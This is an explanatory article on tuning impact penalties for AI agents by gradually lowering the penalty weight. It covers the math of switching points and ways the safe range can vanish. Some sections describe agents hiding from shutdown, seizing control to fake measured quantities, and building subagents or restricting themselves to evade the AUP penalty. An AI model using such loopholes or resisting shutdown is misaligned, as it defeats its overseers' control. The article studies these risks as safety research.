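# Lowering an impact penalty step by step until an AI agent becomes useful

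## What does it mean to turn down an impact penalty step by step?

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's score that grows with how much the agent changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed it to guard against side effects, which are changes an agent causes because nobody thought to forbid them. Suppose a household robot earns points for carrying a cup to the kitchen quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot knocks the vase over because its score doesn't account for the vase. Its designers could add rules about vases, lamps and the cat, but they would still leave out most of what is in the house. An impact penalty covers the vase without a specific rule because it applies to changes in general.

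If the impact penalty is too heavy, a robot never leaves its dock, since even moving a cup changes something, but if it is too light, the robot breaks a vase despite the penalty. Gradual relaxation is a proposed way to find a weight between these extremes. Operators first run the agent under a penalty so heavy that it does nothing, then weaken the penalty in steps and stop as soon as the agent does useful work.

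The proposal grew out of worries about machines much more capable than a kitchen robot. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) consider goals such as filtering spam or curing one person's cancer. A weak system pursues these in roughly the way its designers intended. A very powerful one could also stop spam by shutting down the internet, or eliminate the cancer by killing the patient. They suggested requiring the system to change very little about the world, so that even a badly chosen goal does limited damage.

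### Impact compared with doing nothing

An impact measure, written *I* here, is a number that represents how much a plan changes the world compared with a baseline. The baseline is usually the world in which the agent does nothing, though "doing nothing" has several meanings. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas blocks the signal. The AI then compares the future it predicts if the signal arrives with the future it predicts if the signal is blocked.

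*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. If the baseline is the world when the agent started, the agent is penalized even when a clock's hands move. If it is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt has reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken without the robot. The paper adopts a stepwise baseline, in which the agent compares acting now with not acting now at every moment, so waiting is never penalized. Even this baseline has awkward cases, such as one mentioned in *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), where a self-driving car is entering a curve and "doing nothing" means a crash.

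The other half of the problem is measuring the difference. Every action rearranges atoms, and the rearrangement spreads, so a literal count of changes would make all actions enormous. Armstrong and Levinstein's main suggestion is to describe each possible world *w* by a long list $V_w$ of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Impact is then the largest gap between the probability of any such list with the AI on and its probability with the AI off:

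$$I = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid \text{on}) - P(V_w \mid \text{off}) \right|$$

An impact measure can track millions or billions of quantities, in the hope that no AI could seize power without disturbing some of them. Gradual relaxation keeps such a measure fixed and adjusts only its weight. If the measure assigns a low number to some catastrophe, a heavier weight gives little protection against it.

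### The formula, and why the task score needs a ceiling

The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

$$u - \lambda I$$

where *u*, the task score, rates how well the plan does the assigned task as the designers specified it, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much each unit of impact costs. The higher λ is, the more cautious the agent.

The task score needs an upper limit, and here it runs from 0 to 1. In his earlier LessWrong post *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a paperclip maker whose score rises with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat. Without the cap, every further clip would add to the score, so a plan that turned a continent's industry over to paperclips could outweigh its penalty at any fixed λ, provided that the number of clips grew faster than the measured impact. With the cap, clips beyond the first thousand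 add nothing to the score and may still increase the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score close to the maximum should be fairly easy to reach, so that the agent doesn't need to do anything drastic.

Because the task score is capped at 1, λ also limits the impact of the plans the agent will choose. Doing nothing has an impact of zero and a task score of at least zero, so its total is never negative. A plan with impact *I* totals at most 1 − λ*I*, which is negative once *I* exceeds 1/λ. The agent therefore never chooses a plan whose impact, by its own estimate, is greater than 1/λ. This limit, *r* = 1/λ, is the impact allowance. At λ = 0.1 the allowance is 10 units, and lowering λ to 0.05 doubles it to 20.

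The argument works only if the impact measure can exceed the allowance. Armstrong and Levinstein assume that their measure has no upper limit, but the formula above takes the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. With that formula, once λ drops below 1, the allowance is larger than any possible impact score, so the allowance no longer rules out any plan. The agent might still choose a gentler plan over a very disruptive one, but only because the gentler plan has the better total.

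### The procedure

1. Set λ so high that every useful plan costs more than it earns, which leaves doing nothing as the agent's best plan.
2. Run the agent at that weight.
3. Check whether it has done useful work.
4. If it has not, lower λ by one step and run it again.
5. Stop at the first weight at which the agent does useful work, and leave λ there.

The first step assumes that an agent under a very large penalty will do nothing. A commenter on Armstrong's post disputed this, arguing that if the measure covers the whole world, an AI with a huge penalty to minimise has reason to exert a great deal of power. It might, for instance, deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and push history back towards the course it would have taken without the AI. This danger arises whenever an idle agent already differs from the baseline, for example when the baseline is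 a world where the AI was never switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running, which keeps its mere existence from counting as impact. The stepwise baseline removes the problem by definition, because not acting always has a penalty of zero.

The procedure is meant to find a workable λ without anyone having to know it beforehand. That value is hard to guess because it depends on the units of *I*, the agent's abilities and what the task requires, so a weight that suits one system is little guide to what will suit another. It also depends on the scale of the task reward. If designers multiply that reward by a positive constant and leave λ unchanged, the agent's best behaviour may change. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying λ by the same constant keeps the behaviour as it was.

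A λ that is too high wastes a run, but one that is too low may let the agent destroy what the penalty was meant to protect. The search therefore starts at a very high λ and lowers it, so that early mistakes only waste runs. If all goes well, the first useful setting lies in the safe band, the range of λ values at which the agent does the task and causes no catastrophe.

### Attainable utility preservation

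Work on this procedure most often uses an impact measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It counts any change in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals as impact. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many goals tends to avoid doing either.

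Turner and colleagues define it for an agent that moves through states *s* by taking actions *a*. The designers supply auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, which may be random. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* now and from then on did its best for that goal, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Writing ∅ for the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

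$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

and the agent's reward becomes

$$R - \lambda I, \qquad I = \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where *R* is the reward for the assigned task. Scale is either the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing, or the penalty of some mild action that the designers pick as a yardstick. Dividing by it keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards.

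The absolute value bars in the formula mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains, which may seem harmless, because of how an agent could respond to shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off, and hides from them, becomes better able to achieve nearly every goal than an agent that lets them do it. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

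In a toy example, an agent can tip over a bucket, which paints the square beside it, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its task is to paint the square, which earns a reward of 1. There are four auxiliary goals: a painted square, a clean square, being in the closet, and being outside it. An action's impact is the share of these goals that it puts out of reach. Painting puts the clean square out of reach, so its impact is 1/4. Entering the closet rules out both a painted square and being outside, so its impact is 1/2, and it earns no reward.

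Painting therefore scores 1 − λ/4, and doing nothing scores zero. At λ = 8 painting scores −1, so the agent stays idle. At λ = 4 the two tie, and at λ = 2 painting scores 0.5 and the agent tips the bucket. The closet has a negative score at every positive λ. An operator who started at λ = 8 and kept halving it would see the agent start work by the second halving, and would have no reason to lower λ further.

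AUP has also had some success beyond toy environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it in large, randomly generated worlds that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to their neighbours. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to do its task and avoid many side effects.

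### Where the proposal came from

Armstrong's post on the mathematics of reduced impact, from around 2012, already uses a bounded task score and a penalty for changing the world. The aim is an AI that completes some small goal without converting the universe into computing hardware. Armstrong argues that once the score and the penalty are defined, all that remains is to weight one against the other. He asks for help defining the penalty and offers no method for finding the weight.

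The method appears in a paper by Armstrong and Levinstein, dated 2015 and announced in May 2017 by Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*. They call lowering the penalty's weight "the most obvious option" for getting useful work out of a low-impact AI. The weight starts large enough to ensure no impact and is reduced until some action raises *u*. They doubt that this is safe, and spend most of the chapter on alternatives. One is to exempt the AI's written output from the penalty, which blocks other routes of influence but leaves the message as dangerous as before. Another is to split a task between two AIs. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can answer correctly and still count as having a low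 impact.

In the first version of AUP, from 2018, operators raise an impact budget, *N*, from a small value instead of lowering the penalty weight, λ, from a large one. The unit of the budget is the penalty for a deliberately trivial act, such as signalling a device to make one paperclip. An agent with budget *N* never takes an action whose penalty exceeds *N* such units, for the same reason that an agent with weight λ never exceeds the allowance 1/λ. Raising *N* is the same operation as lowering λ, but equal steps in *N* are unequal steps in λ. Going from *N* = 1 to *N* = 2 halves λ, while going from 10 to 11 reduces it by about 9 per cent. The accompanying advice was to stop raising *N* as soon as the system is useful.

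*Conservative Agency* mentions the idea only briefly. After observing that small values of λ bring side effects back in one test world, Turner and colleagues write that one can "seemingly" decrease λ until the agent is effective, and so reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. A later mathematical treatment divides impact by an allowance, *R*, and increases *R*. In 2023, Naiff and Goel restated the procedure as a way to tune the weight safely "in principle", provided that the agent goes from harmless and idle to harmful and effective smoothly enough to be both safe and useful at some point in between.

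These works use the same letters for different quantities. *R* stands for the impact measure in one, the task reward in another and the allowance in a third.

| Formulation | Task score | Impact | Equivalent of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | *u* | *R* | μ |
| AUP, first version (2018) | *u* | Penalty | 1/(*N* × unit of impact) |
| Turner and colleagues | *R* | Penalty/Scale | λ |
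| Allowance version | *u* | *I* | 1/*R* |
| Naiff and Goel | *V* | *P* | μ |

### Penalties that rise during training

Gradual relaxation lowers the penalty on an agent that can already do the task. Engineers who train an agent from scratch may have reason to raise the penalty instead. An agent that starts by acting at random seldom completes the task, so under a full penalty nearly everything it tries lowers its score, and it may learn to stand still before it finds out how to earn points. Starting λ near zero and raising it lets the agent learn the task first and caution afterwards. The agent is then most reckless early in training, when it can do no real damage if it is in a simulator. Gradual relaxation puts the riskiest settings last, and if the agent is in use by then, it could do real damage.

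Lowering λ also takes more work when the agent learns its behaviour. An agent that compares plans by the formula responds to a new weight at once, but a learned policy keeps the behaviour it acquired under the old weight until it is trained further. The learning agent in *Conservative Agency*, for example, spends the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes moving at random, and Turner and colleagues judge its behaviour only at the end, so trying a smaller λ there amounts to training another agent. The ceiling of 1/λ also holds only for an agent that ranks plans by *u* − λ*I*, and training on that formula doesn't ensure that the agent will rank plans that way in situations it has never met.

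### Three objections

The first setting at which the agent is useful may already be unsafe, because every plan that accomplishes anything may have a large impact. The agent may also go from doing nothing at one setting to causing a catastrophe at the next. If a step lowers the penalty past the safe range, the agent may do damage that raising the penalty again can't undo.

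## How does the agent's choice change as the penalty falls?

Suppose an agent has a fixed list of plans and picks the one with the highest *u* − λ*I*. As λ falls, the agent keeps the same plan over a range of values, then changes to a higher-impact plan at a single value, the switching point between the two.

A plan's total is *u* − λ*I*, where *u* is its task score and *I* is its impact. Neither depends on λ, so the total is a straight line in λ that starts at *u* and drops by *I* for every unit that λ rises. High-impact plans have steep lines, and doing nothing has a flat one. At any λ, the agent picks the plan with the highest line. Two different lines cross at most once, so the agent's preference between any two plans changes at most once as the penalty falls.

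To find the switching point between plans *a* and *b*, set their totals equal and solve for λ:

$$u_a - \lambda I_a = u_b - \lambda I_b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{u_b - u_a}{I_b - I_a}$$

Here *b* has the higher task score and the higher impact. The agent prefers *a* when λ is above the switching point and *b* when λ is below it. The fraction is *b*'s extra task score per extra unit of impact, and λ is the penalty per unit. If *b* instead has the higher score and no more impact than *a*, its total is higher at every positive λ, so the agent never picks *a*.

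*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) proves the same result as Theorem 4. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alex Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*. The post uses the allowance *R* = 1/λ. The agent strictly prefers *b* when *R* exceeds $(I_b - I_a)/(u_b - u_a)$ and is indifferent when *R* equals that fraction. Inverting the fraction gives the formula above.

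### An example with three plans

An agent might have three plans to choose from. Doing nothing has a task score of 0 and an impact of 0, a modest plan has a score of 0.6 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophe has a score of 1 and an impact of 10. The catastrophe can get a perfect score because the task score doesn't measure side effects, just as shutting down the internet would count as perfect spam filtering if only the amount of spam were measured.

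As λ falls, the agent switches from doing nothing to the modest plan at 0.6/1 = 0.6, and from the modest plan to the catastrophe at (1 − 0.6)/(10 − 1) = 0.4/9, or about 0.044. Theorem 4 gives the same second switching point, with *R* = 9/0.4 = 22.5 and 1/22.5 ≈ 0.044. The safe band between the two points is wide, since its top is 13.5 times its bottom.

Operators who start at λ = 100 and keep halving it see an idle agent at 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.13, 1.56 and 0.78. The eighth halving brings λ to 0.39, inside the safe band, and the agent carries out the modest plan. These are the totals from the seventh halving onwards:

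| Halving | λ | Doing nothing | Modest plan | Catastrophe | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 0.781 | 0 | −0.18 | −6.81 | Nothing |
| 8th | 0.391 | 0 | 0.21 | −2.91 | Modest plan |
| 9th | 0.195 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.95 | Modest plan |
| 10th | 0.098 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | Modest plan |
| 11th | 0.049 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Modest plan |
| 12th | 0.024 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.76 | Catastrophe |

Under the procedure, operators should stop at the eighth halving. If they continued, the agent would still choose the modest plan for three more halvings, then choose the catastrophe at the twelfth.

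By the tenth halving, the catastrophe has a higher total than doing nothing, and the agent avoids it only because the modest plan has a higher total still. Without the modest plan, the agent would switch from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe at λ = 1/10, more than twice the value at which it now gives up the modest plan.

TurnTrout illustrates this effect with odd jobs, where dollars stand for task score and hours for impact. Mowing a lawn pays \$20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays \$45 for four. Someone who values an hour at \$10 should mow, because switching to the newspaper route earns only \$25 more for three more hours, or about \$8.33 an hour. The route averages \$11.25 an hour, so it would be worthwhile if mowing weren't an option.

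TurnTrout proves that lowering the penalty always brings diminishing returns. Once the agent has switched to the plan that adds the most task score per extra unit of impact, any higher-scoring plan offers a smaller gain per unit than it did before the switch. Each further switch therefore needs a lower λ than the last.

Someone with a full list of the plans, their scores and their impacts could work out every switch in advance. TurnTrout gives an algorithm that first discards any plan if another plan scores higher with no more impact. It then starts from the best of the lowest-impact plans, finds the plan the agent would switch to first, and repeats from there. The computation grows with the square of the number of plans, and that number is usually huge. For example, an agent that picks one of ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ plans. Gradual relaxation instead finds the first switch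 by running the agent.

### Why impact and task score never fall

As λ falls, the agent's choices can move only towards higher impact and higher task scores, or stay where they are. To prove it, suppose the agent picks plan *a* at weight λ₁ and plan *b* at a lower weight λ₂. Each plan is the best at its own weight, so

$$u_a - \lambda_1 I_a \ge u_b - \lambda_1 I_b$$

$$u_b - \lambda_2 I_b \ge u_a - \lambda_2 I_a$$

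Adding the two lines cancels the task scores and leaves

$$(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)(I_b - I_a) \ge 0$$

The first bracket is positive, so $I_b$ is at least as large as $I_a$. Rearranging the second line then gives

$$u_b - u_a \ge \lambda_2 (I_b - I_a) \ge 0$$

so *b*'s task score is at least as high as *a*'s.

The proof doesn't depend on what the plans are, and the same pattern appears in unrelated fields. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) covers tracking several distant random processes at the lowest total cost, which includes λ times a second quantity. Like impact here, that quantity stays constant over ranges of λ and never increases as λ rises.

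The result means that lowering λ never reduces the agent's impact or productivity, as the agent measures them. Impact can still jump suddenly. In the example, it stays at 1 as λ falls from 0.6 to 0.044, then jumps to 10. The result also covers only measured impact, so the agent may choose a disastrous plan whose impact the measure underrates before it chooses a harmless one.

Under a penalty, the agent also never causes extra impact that doesn't raise its task score. If another plan had a higher task score and no more impact, its total would be higher and the agent would have picked it. The agent's choice is therefore the highest-scoring plan within a hard limit set at that plan's own impact. The operations research paper *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* proves this for any objective and any set of options. However, a plan can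 be the best one within a hard limit and still not be chosen at any penalty weight.

The agent also adopts each plan at a different point under a hard limit than under a penalty. Under a hard limit, the agent in the example would take the modest plan once the limit reached 1, and the catastrophe once it reached 10. Under a penalty, it would take them at allowances of about 1.7 and 22.5. The penalty delays both plans, but it delays the catastrophe more. TurnTrout prefers the penalty partly because it tends to have this effect.

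### The two ends of the range

When the penalty weight λ is high enough, the agent picks the plan with the best task score among those with the least impact, as TurnTrout shows in Lemma 5. That plan is usually to do nothing. But if an active plan also has zero measured impact and earns even a little task score, the agent will carry it out however heavy the penalty is. The agent can therefore start out idle only if every plan that earns task score also has some measured impact.

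Under that condition, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the exact weight at which an agent becomes idle. Their penalty is modelled on AUP. A group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models, scores each action the agent could take, and impact is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a safe default action. If the default has a task score of $u_\varnothing$, the agent takes it whenever λ is at least

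$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \max_{a \ne \varnothing} \frac{u_a - u_\varnothing}{I_a}\right\}$$

λ* is the highest return on impact, compared with the default, of any active plan. In the three-plan example, the return is 0.6 for the modest plan and 0.1 for the catastrophe, so λ* is 0.6.

The penalty weight λ needed to make an agent choose the lower-impact plan can be enormous when plans differ only slightly in impact. TurnTrout compares a plan that has a score of 0 and an impact of 0.99 with one that has a score of a billion and an impact of 1. A sufficiently cautious agent picks the first, which by the switching-point formula requires a λ above 10⁹/0.01, or 100 billion. If the second plan's score were capped at 1, a λ above 100 would be enough.

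Once λ is low enough, the agent chooses a plan with the maximum task score (TurnTrout's Corollary 7), like an ordinary maximiser, which ignores impact. This happens before λ reaches zero. In the example, every λ below 0.044 produces the same catastrophe, so a positive λ doesn't show that the penalty is still restraining the agent. At that stage the penalty only breaks ties, by making the agent pick the plan with the least impact among those with the maximum score.

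The last switch can also come very late. TurnTrout points out that if a computer stores scores as 32-bit numbers, the best plan may beat the next best by only about 10⁻⁷. If the best plan had 10 more units of impact, the agent would switch to it only when λ fell below 10⁻⁸. The agent would then accept a large increase in impact for an improvement too small to notice.

### What operators learn from an idle agent

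If the agent stays idle, no plan has a total above zero at the current λ. Every plan's task score *u* is therefore at most λ*I*, so no plan has a task score of more than λ per unit of impact.

Operators can use the agent's inaction to calculate a lower limit on the impact of useful plans. If the agent is still idle at λ = 0.78, any plan with a task score of 0.6 must have an impact of at least 0.6/0.78, or about 0.77. Each time operators halve λ and the agent stays idle, this minimum doubles. A long run of inaction is mildly bad news, because it means useful work will have a higher impact than the operators might have hoped.

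While an agent is doing nothing, operators can't tell from its behavior which plan it will choose next. Suppose a second agent has no modest plan and can choose only between doing nothing and causing the catastrophe. For the first seven halvings from λ = 100, it does nothing, like the agent in the example. At the eighth, the agent in the example starts useful work, but the second agent stays idle through the ninth. At the tenth, with λ at about 0.098, the second agent causes the catastrophe.

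Armstrong and Levinstein describe an extreme case in which operators lower the weight for a million steps while the agent does nothing, and the next step takes the weight past the safe range and makes the agent dangerous. They attribute this partly to how little anyone knows about the correct weight, and so about how fast to approach it. The idle steps give no warning, because the agent does nothing whether it is far from choosing a catastrophic action or about to choose one.

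Even if operators could see the agent's best total as well as its behaviour, they would learn no more while it was idle. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026) studies when to intervene to help patients keep to their treatment, with a penalty λ on each intervention. The best achievable total is piecewise linear in λ, and the slope of each segment depends only on the strategy in use. For the agent here, the slope is minus the impact of its current plan, so while it is idle the slope is zero and the total stays at zero, whatever other plans it has.

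Operators learn much more from the first useful run. If the agent is idle at λ = 0.78 and active at 0.39, its plan must offer between 0.39 and 0.78 units of task score per unit of impact. If the task score is 0.6, operators can infer that the agent estimates the plan's impact at between about 0.77 and 1.54. Any plan with a perfect score must have an impact of at least 1.8, since the agent would otherwise have chosen it. The next plan the agent chooses could still have an impact of 2 or of 10.

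### What the model leaves out

The results above assume that the agent always finds the best plan. Near a switching point, a small error can change its choice. At the eleventh halving in the example, the modest plan's total is only 0.04 higher than the catastrophe's. If the agent estimated the catastrophe's impact as 9 instead of 10, the switching point would move from 0.044 to 0.4/8 = 0.05, and the agent would choose the catastrophe one halving early. Imperfect search can also break the rule that impact never falls as the penalty weight is lowered, because the agent may overlook a lower-impact plan at one weight and find it at a lower weight.

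The list of plans may change too. In Overman and Bayati's model, the available actions depend on the situation, so each situation has its own λ*. A weight that keeps the agent idle in one situation may let it act in another, and the agent is sure to stay idle everywhere only if the weight is at least the largest of these values. An agent may also discover a new plan. Its behaviour can then change while λ stays the same, and what operators inferred from earlier runs may no longer hold.

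The sudden switches depend partly on the list being finite. Suppose instead that the agent can do any amount of work, and that the task score is the square root of the impact, up to an impact of 1. The agent then chooses an impact of 1/(4λ²) for any λ of at least 0.5. At λ = 100 it earns a task score of 0.005, and each halving of λ doubles the score and quadruples the impact until the score reaches 1. This agent is never completely idle, and it never jumps between very different plans.

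The model also covers only one decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. To apply the theorems to an agent that acts over time, TurnTrout takes *u* to be the policy's total reward and *I* its total penalty, counting later amounts less in both. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) confirms that the same geometry applies to policies. When an agent combines several goals by giving each a fixed weight, every policy's combined score changes linearly with the weights, and the best policies' scores form a surface made of flat pieces.

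The model doesn't cover an agent that makes many decisions and faces a separate penalty for each. Ten modest plans, each with an impact of 1 and well within the allowance, could together change the world as much as the catastrophe does. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar concern about a series of low-impact AIs whose decisions add up to a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but they call this a patch and don't claim it rules out further problems.

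## Can the first useful setting already be unsafe?

In the three-plan example above, the agent chooses the modest plan over a wide range of penalty weights before it switches to the catastrophic one. That range exists only because of the scores and impacts in the example. With other numbers, the agent can go straight from doing nothing to causing a catastrophe. The safe band is then empty, meaning that no λ makes the agent both useful and safe.

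### When any visible action has a large impact

The main problem with turning down the penalty, according to Armstrong and Levinstein, is that low impact may often be incompatible with doing anything useful. Suppose an AI under a heavy penalty finally acts, and people can tell that it has. They report and discuss it, and the news may affect AI development, economic policy and philosophy. If the AI can predict these changes, they count as impact, even if all it did was filter one inbox. It must then either do nothing or have a large impact.

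Prediction matters here because Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count the untraceable consequences that every action has. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because breakfast is apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. They still class the breakfast as low-impact, since many minor events could have swung the election. The effects of news coverage are easier to foresee. A more capable AI would foresee more of them, so this problem probably gets worse as AI improves.

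A large impact can be beneficial. For example, news that an AI had found a cancer drug might leave the world better off. But λ applies equally to beneficial and harmful impact. If operators lower it until the agent will accept the publicity from finding the drug, the agent will also accept other plans with the same measured impact and an equally good task score, and some of those may be catastrophic.

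The penalty for publicity depends on the impact measure. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one where the AI was never switched on, so any trace of the AI can count as impact. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), a news report counts only if it changes how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals. AUP may penalize publicity much less, though perhaps still a little, since people who hear that an AI is useful might give it more resources.

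### When the agent skips the useful plan

The safe band can also be empty when useful work has a low impact. Suppose the modest plan has a task score of 0.3 and an impact of 1, while the catastrophe has a score of 1 and an impact of 3. These are the totals as λ falls:

| λ | Doing nothing | Modest plan | Catastrophe | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | Nothing |
| 0.34 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.02 | Nothing |
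| 0.33 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.01 | Catastrophe |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | Catastrophe |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Catastrophe |

As λ falls, the agent switches from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan at λ = 1/3. The modest plan doesn't score higher than doing nothing until λ drops below 0.3, and by then the catastrophic plan scores much higher than both. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because the modest plan doesn't score highest at any λ.

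To find the general condition, write *m* for the modest plan and *c* for the catastrophe, which has the higher score and the higher impact. Doing nothing has a score and an impact of zero. The modest plan beats doing nothing when λ is below $u_m/I_m$, and it beats the catastrophe when λ is above the switching point between the two. Some λ meets both requirements only if

$$\frac{u_c - u_m}{I_c - I_m} < \frac{u_m}{I_m}$$

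Multiplying out and cancelling $u_m I_m$ from both sides leaves $u_c I_m < u_m I_c$, or

$$\frac{u_m}{I_m} > \frac{u_c}{I_c}$$

The agent therefore chooses the modest plan only if that plan yields more task score per unit of impact than the catastrophe does. Here the modest plan yields 0.3 and the catastrophe yields 0.333, so the agent never chooses the modest plan. If the modest plan's score were 0.34, the agent would choose it only between λ = 0.33 and λ = 0.34, and operators could easily step over that narrow range.

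A graph of task score against impact shows the same condition. Each plan is a point, and a straight line connects doing nothing to the catastrophe. The agent never chooses a plan below this line. At an impact of 1, the line is at a score of 0.333, so the modest plan, which has the same impact but scores 0.3, falls just below it.

Each point on the line represents a gamble between the outcomes at its two ends. If an agent had a 30 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe and otherwise did nothing, its average score would be 0.3 and its average impact 0.9. The modest plan has the same score but slightly more impact, so an agent that judges plans by these averages would prefer the 30 per cent chance of catastrophe.

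Any weighted sum of two goals has this limit. Changing the weights moves the choice along the outer edge of the plot but skips every option in a dent in that edge. A hard cap on impact avoids the problem. In this example, any cap from 1 up to just below 3 would make the agent choose the modest plan, and operators could find such a cap by raising it slowly from zero.

Designers can also combine the two goals using curved functions instead of a plain weighted sum. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) do this in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, partly because designers may not be able to specify a suitable threshold in advance. One of their functions leaves the performance objective unchanged and squares any violation of the safety objective, so it penalizes large violations disproportionately more.

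Squaring the impacts in the example leaves the modest plan's at 1 and raises the catastrophe's from 3 to 9. The modest plan now yields 0.3 per unit of squared impact, and the catastrophe only 0.11. The agent adopts the modest plan at λ = 0.3 and keeps it until λ falls to 0.7/8, or about 0.088, so there is a safe range of λ whose top is 3.4 times its bottom. This works only if the measure already rates the catastrophe's impact well above the modest plan's. Squaring also reduces the penalty on impacts below 1.

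When there are many plans, the agent first switches from doing nothing to the plan with the highest score per unit of impact. That plan may be harmless but useless. Suppose the agent can also tidy a few files, for a score of 0.01 and an impact of 0.02. It starts doing so at λ = 0.5. If operators keep lowering λ to get something more useful, the agent switches to the catastrophe at about 0.33. The modest plan would not overtake tidying until λ reached 0.296.

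Publicity can eliminate a safe band in the same way. In the earlier example, where the modest plan scored 0.6 for an impact of 1, the safe band ran from λ = 0.6 down to 0.044. If news coverage adds the same amount to the impact of anything the agent does, the bottom of the band stays the same, because the difference in impact between the two plans hasn't changed. The top falls, because the modest plan now has more impact compared with doing nothing. If publicity adds 5 units, the top drops to 0.1. If it adds 12.5, the top meets the bottom and the band disappears.

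This makes Armstrong and Levinstein's objection more precise. A catastrophe may still have a larger impact than useful work, but if publicity accounts for most of the impact of both, their penalties are nearly the same. The agent then prefers the plan with the higher task score.

### When the measure underrates a harmful plan

The discussion so far assumes that the impact figures are correct. But the agent uses its own estimates, and if it underestimates a harmful plan's impact, it can choose that plan too early as the penalty is lowered.

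In the earlier example, the catastrophe had an impact of 10, so the agent would choose the modest plan first. If the catastrophe's measured impact were below 1/0.6, or about 1.67, it would yield more score per unit of impact than the modest plan, and the agent would choose it first. A measured impact of zero would be even worse, because no λ would hold the agent back. Overestimating the impact of useful work is just as dangerous. If the modest plan's measured impact were above 6, the agent would again choose the catastrophe first.

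Mistakes like these could arise in several ways. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and then set the tracked quantities to any values it liked, so their list of quantities can only work by stopping the AI before it takes control. They also worry about an AI that modifies itself. The AI calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates, so if designers define the penalty carelessly, changing how the AI processes its inputs could change what counts as impact.

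Stuart Armstrong works out one loophole in detail in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. AUP measures changes in what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent has a reason to build a second agent and let it do the work. The first agent programs the second to stay out of its way at first. The first agent could then still pursue each auxiliary goal exactly as well as before, so it incurs no penalty for building the second. From then on the first agent does nothing, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes. The second agent has no penalty, so it can do as it likes once its short wait is over.

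When the baseline is instead a world where the agent never acted, the second agent is still somewhat restricted. For example, it may have to avoid bringing about the auxiliary goals. But the first agent may still have to give up some control over it. If the second agent obeyed every order, its abilities would count as the first agent's own, and the penalty would cover them again.

Armstrong thinks the problem is more general than building helpers. If impact depends on what an agent could do in future, the agent can lower its impact by restricting its own options. In his example, a robot on a grid is penalized for coming within easy reach of a red button. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the button without ever being able to press it, and so avoid the penalty. A penalty meant to limit what the agent is able to do then limits only what it does,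 which is a much weaker restriction.

Armstrong finds that a second agent lets the first escape limits on gaining ability, but not limits on losing it. The loophole therefore undermines AUP more than relative reachability, a measure that tries to keep an agent able to reach many different states of the world. The examples are small and artificial. In practice, building a second agent would use up resources, and a long list of auxiliary goals would add many constraints. Armstrong replies that a capable agent also has far more actions to choose from. And the agent only has to make the penalty smaller than it would otherwise be for the same work, not eliminate it.

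Lowering λ slowly doesn't protect against an unsafe plan that has a high task score and almost no measured impact. Such a plan has a higher return than doing the task as intended, so the agent will choose it first, however small the steps are. The agent's impact estimate wouldn't alert operators either, because it would be low.

### Why catastrophes may lie far away

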